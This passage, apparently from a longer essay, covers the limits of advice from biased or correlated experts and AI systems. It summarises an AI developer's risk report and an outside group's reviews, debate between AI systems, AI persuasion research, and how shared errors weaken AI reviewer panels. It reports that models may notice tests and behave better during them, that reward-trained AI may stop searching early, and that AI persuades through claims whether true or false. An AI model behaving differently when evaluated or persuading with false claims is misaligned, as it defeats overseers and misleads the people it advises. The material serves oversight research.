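Policymakers who question analysts closely can also push them towards a preferred answer without ordering anybody to change a conclusion. If officials accept every alarming report and send every reassuring one back for more work, the alarming ones will reach the president sooner and in greater numbers, even though each analyst has been honest.

The Silberman–Robb commission found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's judgement on Iraqi weapons, but conceded that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. Paul Pillar, a senior intelligence official when the assessments were made, argued instead in a 2006 article that the administration's steady demand for material supporting war had influenced analysts' work. The commission could not fully test that argument because it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Butler's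 committee found no deliberate distortion by British analysts, but recommended that the head of the committee that approves their assessments be "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in a last job before retirement.

Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape a judgement around a policy preference and lets them complain in confidence to an official, the ombuds. It cannot protect them from dismissal by the person at the top. In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two leaders of the council that produces National Intelligence Estimates. Weeks earlier the council had contradicted the president's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics said the removals were an example of it. An outsider who cannot read the evidence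 has trouble telling who is right. One useful sign is whether officials question welcome conclusions as hard as unwelcome ones.

An official can easily pressure an AI system in a different way, by asking it again. If a model gives an unwelcome answer 70% of the time, an official who runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one welcome answer. Requiring officials to report every run would remove much of the temptation.

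### A company's report on its own AI

AI companies now write assessments of this kind about their own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses how likely the company's models are to cause a catastrophe. Outsiders cannot inspect the unreleased models or most of the internal evidence, so they must rely on words such as "unlikely" and "low". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between its first report and the August one. Readers cannot tell from the two ratings alone whether the risk had grown by half or tenfold.

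Anthropic states that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that remains undetected. It offers four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and tests of the current models. Anthropic says that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But if models can recognise a test and behave better during it, experience with earlier models and tests of current ones could both be falsely reassuring for the same reason. Anthropic lists this possibility among its report's limitations. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned in March whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, given how often models notice they are being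 evaluated.

METR reviewed the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, policymakers need a new assessment for every stronger model, since that protection is temporary.

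They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that the company would always report low risk when the risk is low. A report of low risk should then lower the reader's estimate to about 1% if the company's methods would miss a high risk one time in ten, but only to about 7% if they would miss it seven times in ten.

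METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. These led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public report had reason to be more reassured than METR was. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing. Because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, their agreement about the risk is not a second source. They could catch a weak argument or a public summary that was too favourable, but not a false statement in the internal report unless it contradicted something else there.

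METR has since had better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's, because some safety information is too sensitive to publish. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from models automating AI research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

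Anthropic's public report had been more definite than the private one on a related question. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public sentence may have matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, as the public version of the Iraq estimate did. By October, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

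METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic thought the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust. A legislature could ask for its own technical staff to read the unredacted version in confidence, though few members of Congress used that kind of access when they had it to the full intelligence estimate on Iraq in 2002.

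## Having experts argue against each other

A company reporting on its own AI usually wants its readers to make a particular decision, just like an agency asking for money. One old remedy is to hear the other side, as courts do. How much this helps depends on what each side can prove and how much a single biased adviser would have revealed anyway.

### What one biased adviser can convey

Suppose a minister has to set a research agency's budget. The right figure is equally likely to be anything from zero to £100 million, and only the agency's head knows it. The minister wants to get as close to it as possible, but the head always wants £5 million more than the right figure. Both of them know this, and the minister cannot check anything the head says.

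The minister cannot get the head to reveal the exact figure. If the minister believed every number, the head would add £5 million, and if the minister subtracted £5 million to correct for this, the head would add £10 million. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser in the head's position can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Economists call this "cheap talk" because a false message is as easy to send as a true one and the listener cannot verify either.

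In this example there can be at most three ranges.

| Message | Right budget lies between | Minister grants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | £0 and £13.3 million | £6.7 million |
| Middle | £13.3 million and £46.7 million | £30 million |
| High | £46.7 million and £100 million | £73.3 million |

The head has no reason to lie about the range. If the right budget is £10 million, the head wants £15 million. Saying "low" brings a grant £8.3 million smaller than that, while saying "middle" brings one £15 million larger. The first range ends at £13.3 million because, when that is the right budget, the head wants £18.3 million, which is halfway between the two grants.

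Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a lecture for economics students at MIT, gives the general rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a bias of b, each cut point follows from the two before it:

aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. Here b is 1/20, so each range is 1/5 wider than the last, and the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. Four ranges would need more than 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5, but the whole scale has length 1. If b is 1/4 or more, even two ranges will not fit, and the minister learns nothing.

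The messages are least precise at the end of the scale the adviser favours. "High" covers more than half of all possible budgets, so a board told that a project needs a lot of money learns little about how much it needs.

The minister's typical error (the root mean square) is about £29 million without advice and £13 million with the three messages. It would be only £5 million if the minister let the head choose the budget. In this model, letting the head decide is better than listening and then deciding whenever the bias is below about £29 million. This is another argument for giving up formal authority, but it holds only if the minister knows the bias is small, because a minister who has misjudged the head's aims could end up with a far larger error.

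The minister can sometimes learn more by asking a different question, such as how many new laboratories the agency needs. Suppose it needs up to three, at £25 million each. A head who needs one wants £30 million. Asking for one would bring £25 million and asking for two would bring £50 million, so the honest answer gets the head closer to £30 million. This works as long as the head's bias, here £5 million, is less than half the cost of a laboratory.

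Advisers may also rank options honestly. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. The seller would praise either good to make a sale, but has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a research director who wants every project funded might still rank them honestly. A board that only asks whether to fund a project learns nothing, because the director always says yes. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, since a seller with even a slight preference between the goods might recommend the preferred one.

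### Adding a second adviser

Krishna and Morgan extended the model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. According to *A model of expertise* (2001), consulting a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if their biases are opposed. If the head of the agency and its staff union both want a bigger budget, neither has much reason to expose the other's exaggeration, but a Treasury official who wants a smaller budget does. The whole truth never comes out if each expert speaks only once, though a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal it.

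A minister who has heard from an enthusiast should therefore look for a sceptic who knows the subject, rather than a milder enthusiast. Choosing people for their opinions, as the organisers of Team B did, guarantees that they will disagree with the other side, but they may lack the necessary knowledge.

In some models, the minister can go further and learn the exact figure by punishing disagreement. The advisers report separately, and if their reports differ, the minister does something they both dislike, such as cancelling the programme. An adviser who expects the other to be truthful then gains nothing by lying. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and concedes that a suitable punishment may not exist. Another problem is that experts in these models never disagree honestly, whereas real researchers often do. The minister would therefore punish honest mistakes, and the advisers could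 protect themselves by agreeing on a story beforehand.

The minister has another option when a decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two or more advisers can generally reveal everything they know in such cases, however strongly their interests conflict with the decision-maker's. Suppose the minister must decide how much to spend in total and how to divide it between schools and hospitals. A Treasury official wants to spend less but does not care about the division. An education official wants more for schools but does not care about the total. The minister can ask the Treasury official about the division and the education official about the total, since neither has a reason to lie about that part.

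This also assumes that both advisers know the facts. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) shows that, in its model, the decision-maker cannot fully learn the truth, however many advisers they consult. People also fall short of the theory. In laboratory games with several advisers, advisers usually convey only part of what they know. They exaggerate, and the people they advise rely on rules of thumb that are not always rational.

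### Evidence that advisers can hide but not fake

Having experts argue against each other is much more promising when they have to support their claims with evidence that someone can check. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses advisers who can leave things out but cannot state anything false.

Suppose a manufacturer runs five safety tests on a pump and shows a buyer only the three best results. A buyer who knows there were five tests can assume the missing results are terrible. If one of them is only mediocre, the manufacturer does better to show it, and by the same reasoning ends up revealing everything. A novice may not know there were five tests, but a rival manufacturer might, and would gain by telling the buyer about the missing results. Competition can therefore partly substitute for expertise when a buyer does not know what to ask.

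Having experts argue against each other works only if, for every wrong decision the buyer might make, someone has both the evidence against it and a reason to present it. For example, if two competing manufacturers use the same faulty seal, neither will tell the buyer about it.

Evidence also has to be gathered before anyone can reveal it, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two partisans may gather more of it than one neutral investigator. Suppose a regulator can extend the use of a drug, withdraw it or leave the rules alone, and can reward investigators only according to the decision. Evidence for the drug leads to an extension and evidence against it leads to withdrawal, but if both kinds turn up, they cancel out and nothing changes. An investigator who is paid for a change and has found evidence for the drug will not look for evidence against it, because they would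 lose the reward if they found any. One who is paid when nothing changes has no reason to look for either kind. If the regulator instead hires two advocates and pays each one when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search.

The argument assumes that the regulator cannot pay for evidence directly or see how hard anyone looked for it. A buyer with an AI researcher's complete records could check whether it searched for evidence on both sides, which weakens the case for using two researchers. But if the developer trained the AI with rewards that depended on the final decision, the AI might have learned to stop searching early, as the paid investigator does.

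### How a novice can choose between two experts

These models give little guidance on how a judge who does not understand the arguments should decide. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' abilities (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

The arguments are the hardest to use. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice also cannot tell how well they support the conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to this literature, likewise describes a novice's attempt to settle the disputed issue personally as extremely unpromising.

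Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest knowledge, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without that knowledge.

A novice who can't follow the argument can still count how many other experts support each side. But an expert who merely repeats a guru's opinion adds no evidence for it. Credentials show mainly that the people who awarded them approved of the candidate's methods and beliefs. If a whole field exaggerates its results to attract funding, its experts will agree with each other and have good credentials, so neither check will reveal the exaggeration.

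Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap may come from companies choosing to study their most promising drugs, but a novice still has good reason to be less impressed by a favourable result that a company has paid for. Knowing the experts' interests doesn't help a novice choose between them when those interests are similar, as they often are for expert witnesses in a trial.

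Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, laypeople can't evaluate the prediction now, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. A long run of such successes is hard to explain by luck, especially when there were many possible answers. A doctor who repeatedly picks a drug that works from among thousands is probably not guessing. Experts who have proved themselves this way can vouch for others, including those they trained.

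An expert's interests and track record are the most useful evidence for a novice who cannot follow the argument at all. But a juror usually cannot look up a witness's past predictions, and a researcher who says that a future AI system will be safe may have no record on comparable questions.

### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

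Suppose one system states the total of a ledger with about a million entries, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The judge cannot add up a million numbers, so the rules require the first system to give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, either the subtotals do not add up to it, which the judge can check, or at least one subtotal is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single entry, which the judge can look up.

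This works because the opponent knows at each step which half contains the error. An opponent who had to guess would have about a one in a million chance of reaching a single false entry. In arguments about research, the opponent can be forced to guess. In experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument whose flaw the honest side could not locate, and the judge could not tell that argument from a sound one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules under which an honest debater can still win, but their proof assumes that small changes in the estimated probabilities of the steps do not greatly change the conclusion.

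In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI systems read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judges, who were people or weaker AI models, could not read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. They chose the right answer more often after a debate than unaided or after hearing a single system argue for one answer. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, so in this setting persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

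Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of questions the same year, including mathematics and coding, with AI models as the judges. The judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser whom the researchers had assigned to a side at random. Debate improved most clearly on the judge answering alone when the debaters had read something the judge had not, and the results were mixed on other questions. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge contested claims about COVID-19, and a debate between two AI systems again helped them more than a single AI adviser did.

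Debate has succeeded most clearly when the judges had not read a document that the debaters had. Someone who has not read a story can still understand a sentence from it, so genuine quotations gave the debaters the kind of evidence that Milgrom and Roberts had in mind. A program director deciding whether an experiment was well designed may have every document and still not understand the experiment. For debate to work, the opponent must also be able to see the other debater's error, which is less likely if both run on the same model.

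### Whether the more persuasive side is right

AI systems have become very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

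In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made more claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' reply length and pace. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

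Making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. When more of the claims were false, listeners were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the people, and others were far less accurate.

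These results undermine the signs that Goldman hoped a novice could use to judge the experts in a debate. An AI system can reply quickly and smoothly to every point, with plenty of apparent evidence, whether it is right or wrong. Among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a board usually votes long before then.

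However, nobody in these conversations argued the other side. The topics were also policy positions, on which people can reasonably differ, so the study could not measure whether listeners ended up closer to the truth. The study is strong evidence against trusting a single persuasive adviser but much weaker evidence against debate.

An opponent can help a great deal when a judge faces more claims than they can check. Suppose an AI system makes 37 claims, four of them false, and the judge has time to check five. A judge who picks five at random has a 54% chance of missing all four false claims. An opponent who knows the subject can point out the false ones. A dishonest opponent could waste the judge's time by challenging true claims, so the rules should limit how many challenges each side may make. They could also limit the length of each reply and require a source for each claim. Shorter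 replies would reduce the advantage of speed, but they might leave out something the judge needs to know.

Winning a debate is good evidence of being right only if the lay judge can check the points that decide it. A human expert may lose a fast text debate to an AI system just because the expert is slower. A debate between two AI systems that write equally fast would avoid this problem, but the judge might still be unable to tell a sound argument from a fluent one.

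A principal can test debate on questions that specialists can already answer, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for assistance in general. The same AI system should argue the true side in half of them and the false side in the other half. If the judge sides with the system equally often in both halves, the verdicts carry no information about the truth. If the true side wins 70% of the time, someone who thought the two sides equally likely should be about 70% confident in the judge's verdict, provided the test questions are as difficult to judge as the real one.

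## Second opinions from copies of the same AI model

A second reviewer is useful only if it can see the mistakes in the work it reviews, just as an opponent in a debate must be able to see the other side's mistakes. A research director could never ask thirty physicists to read every report, but can easily run thirty copies of an AI model on each one. If all thirty approve, the director may feel almost certain that the report is sound.

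Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws in such a report. If they miss flaws independently, all three will miss the same flaw 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. Suppose instead that 15% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all three share, and that each reviewer independently misses about 6% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% overall, but together they miss just over 15%, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly help. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each would catch about 80% of the flaws in both cases.

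### What thirty opinions are worth

Correlation, written ρ, measures how far two reviewers' errors go together. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes say nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of opinions is the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as a set of N correlated ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance of the error by N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N instead, so the effective number of independent estimates is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Survey statisticians use this formula because neighbours tend to give similar answers, which makes ten interviews on one street less informative than ten across a city.

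| Correlation between errors | 3 opinions | 30 opinions | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.591 | 1.4 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The three reviewers with the shared blind spot have a correlation of about 0.7, so they amount to about 1.2 independent reviewers. The formula is exact for averages of equally variable, equally correlated estimates, but it is only a rough guide for votes, because the outcome of a vote also depends on whether most of the voters share a mistake or only a few do.

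### Thirty copies and one mistake

The last two correlations in the table come from an unusually large experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen small open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. They worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies of the same model, and each copy answered before seeing the others' answers. The correct answers ranged from tiny fractions to very large numbers, so the researchers measured errors in powers of ten.

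Each error combines the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, with a random part that varies between attempts. Averaging the copies' answers removes only the random part, just as weighing yourself thirty times will not correct a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high. For the typical model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance in its errors, and two copies' errors had a correlation of 0.906. The correlation between two different models' errors was 0.591.

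A team of thirty copies typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's, and 5.4% smaller at best. If the copies' answers to each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the team's error would have been 74 to 79% smaller.

Discussion made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. In teams of five, each copy read the others' answers and revised its own, twice. The spread of answers fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, three or more of the five copies gave exactly the same number on at least half the questions. The shared part of the error hardly changed. Averaging and discussion together reduced the error by 2.1%, at fifteen times the cost of asking one copy. Copies that revised without seeing other answers improved by at least as much, although their final answers were further apart. So the small improvement seems to have come from trying again,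 and the agreement from reading each other's answers. A software fault caused some teams to see misread numbers, but excluding those teams did not change these results.

The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and were run with extended reasoning turned off and a limit on answer length. The strongest current models reason at length and can look facts up, so their copies may share less error. Fermi problems also depend heavily on facts that a model either has or lacks. For these reasons, 0.906 is a poor estimate for copies of a leading model reviewing a research paper, but it shows how little a large team can add.

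Larger models can repeat their mistakes too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took wrong answers from two models and generated three more answers to each question. All three matched the original wrong answer in four of nine cases for a DeepSeek model and two of eight for a Sonnet model. One of these repeated errors was about where an early ambulance came from.

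### When copies do help

Copies help with random slips, such as a dropped minus sign or an overlooked page. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of nine copies will be right 98% of the time. If it is instead always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, the majority will be right 80% of the time. Asking every question twice can distinguish the two cases, since the answers would differ on 32% of questions in the first case and never in the second.

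Voting can also reduce accuracy. If the model gets a question right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine copies will be right only 27% of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found one case in which copies helped a lot. On 15 questions about how many objects a container held, thirty copies of one model reduced the error by 21.7%, though the typical model still improved by only 2.1%. Random variation made up more of the error on these questions than on the others, so averaging could remove more of it.

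Copies are also useful when somebody can check the answers, because only one attempt then needs to be right. In an experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a model tried each of 30 competition mathematics problems twelve times. The right answer appeared at least once for 17 problems, so a buyer with a reliable way to check would have had all 17. The right answer was the most common one for only 11.

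### Different companies, similar mistakes

A second opinion from another company's model is only partly independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. This measure leaves out cases where models agree because both are right. On four-option questions, random errors would match a third of the time, but across pairs drawn from 71 models they matched about 60% of the time. On another set of questions, errors across pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

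Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%. A third of their answers to that 1% will match, so they will agree on about 81.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity score is 0.52, on a scale where independent models score 0. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher scores, even when compared only with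 models from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this.

AI judges also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key, and found this bias in all nine, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family estimated that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although they scored 41% and 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge with a mistaken belief marks the same mistake as correct, and marks down a better model that gets the question right. An AI reviewer may therefore approve work that repeats its own errors and reject work that corrects them.

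Both studies used older models, but newer ones also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so three judges from three companies gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. In a wider group of six leading models, two models from different companies were about as alike as two from Google.

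Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this. If three judges err independently on about 5% of questions, and 3% of the official answers are wrong, the test would usually mark all three judges wrong on that 3%. Their errors would then seem to have a correlation of about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the answer key barely changed their estimate for five weaker models, each judging under two sets of instructions. But those models made so many mistakes that a few errors in the key mattered less.

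Unanimity among different models is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel did no better than its best single member.

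The correlation was even higher in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 past events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. Some of the 0.77 also reflects surprising events rather than shared misconceptions, because an event that nobody expected pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

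On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of fifteen models was less accurate than the best model alone. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave the models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 90.5% of the time. The vote did worse partly because it counted models scoring below 60% equally with the best. Even so, fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. The models fell short of that because those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

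Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. That does not follow, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

### Why models share mistakes

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they have the same knowledge and the same gaps. Different companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same public text. Reviewers may also receive the same misleading instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that different models can repeat the same published answer or overlook the same missing file.

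Researchers have not established how much each cause contributes. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by training three small models further on preferences between answers, a common final stage of training. The correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15, so this stage alone probably does not explain why leading models are so alike. When two models differed only in the random starting point of this training, their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

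Human experts with similar training share blind spots too. Until the 1980s most doctors learned that stress and stomach acid caused ulcers, so a patient who consulted five of them would probably have heard the same wrong explanation five times. Two doctors in Perth, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, then showed that a bacterium caused most ulcers. Doctors who learn the same theory still have different patients and careers, so some of them may notice what the others have missed. Copies of a model start out with no such differences, though they may acquire some if they work on different data.

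On Kohli's questions, ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models were. The comparison favours people because the study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct.

### Making the second opinion different

The easiest remedies mostly fail. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and increased the randomness of the models' output, but the effective number of judges stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that more randomness made copies disagree more but changed the team's error by about 1% at most.

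Using models from different developers sometimes helps a lot. In Liu's experiment, a panel of four models from different companies solved each mathematics problem independently, and Liu picked whichever of the first model's twelve answers matched the panel's. This found the right answer for all 17 problems where the twelve answers included it, compared with 11 for the vote among copies. The method suits mathematics because there are many ways to get a number wrong, so wrong answers rarely match. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance, and the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on 3% of the questions.

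Reviewing finished work is closer to what a research director needs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 64 of the errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

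Adding a weak model to a panel can make the result worse even if it adds independence. Hossain and colleagues added five much weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The enlarged panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set of questions, about safety, the enlarged panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried clearly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

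Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more than using a different model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. AI agents proposed changes to computer systems, such as restarting a job or changing someone's access, and two AI checks both had to approve each change. The table gives the share of unsafe proposals that both checks approved.

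| | Both checks use the same source | Second check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for both checks | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model for the second check | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Two models reading the same out-of-date record approved the same dangerous change, much as analysts in different agencies were misled by Curveball. The experiment's design favoured independent sources, because the researchers deliberately made the shared source out of date in many cases. The checking models were also very small, and a follow-up test on financial documents did not reproduce the benefit of an independent source. With the independent source, the main checking model also wrongly rejected more safe proposals, 26.5% compared with 12.1%. In AI research, the equivalent of using an independent source would be to have the second agent rerun the experiment with its own code and data instead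 of rereading the first agent's report.

Another approach is to have one model express the same idea in two very different ways. A formal specification states exactly what a program should do, so that a computer can check the program against it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program must find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that one model wrote for this task, eight made the same mistake, allowing −1 even when such a place existed. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the mistake.

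Dai and colleagues had the model write each specification in two small formal languages, designed so that the structure of an answer in one could not be copied into the other. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved that the two versions had the same meaning. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on a harder one. When both versions were wrong, they had the same meaning in 21.9% of cases on the first benchmark and 5.7% on the second, compared with 25.2% and 10.1% when both versions were written in a single language.

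The method accepted a specification for only 30% of tasks on the first benchmark and 9% on the second, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Most of the rejections were justified, because the model had produced at least one correct specification for only 39% and 13% of the tasks. But in more than a third of its failures, the method accepted an incorrect specification.

Human reviewers are likely to make different mistakes from a model's, though none of these studies measured how much a person adds to a panel of models. The benefit shrinks if the person consults the same model before giving an opinion. Spiro looked for this kind of influence among forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, using 179 questions open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts did not move significantly towards the models' answers once Spiro accounted for both moving towards the truth. However, the study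 had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and a chatbot might not easily sway such experienced forecasters. A director can reduce the risk by collecting the human reviewer's opinion before showing them the AI's.

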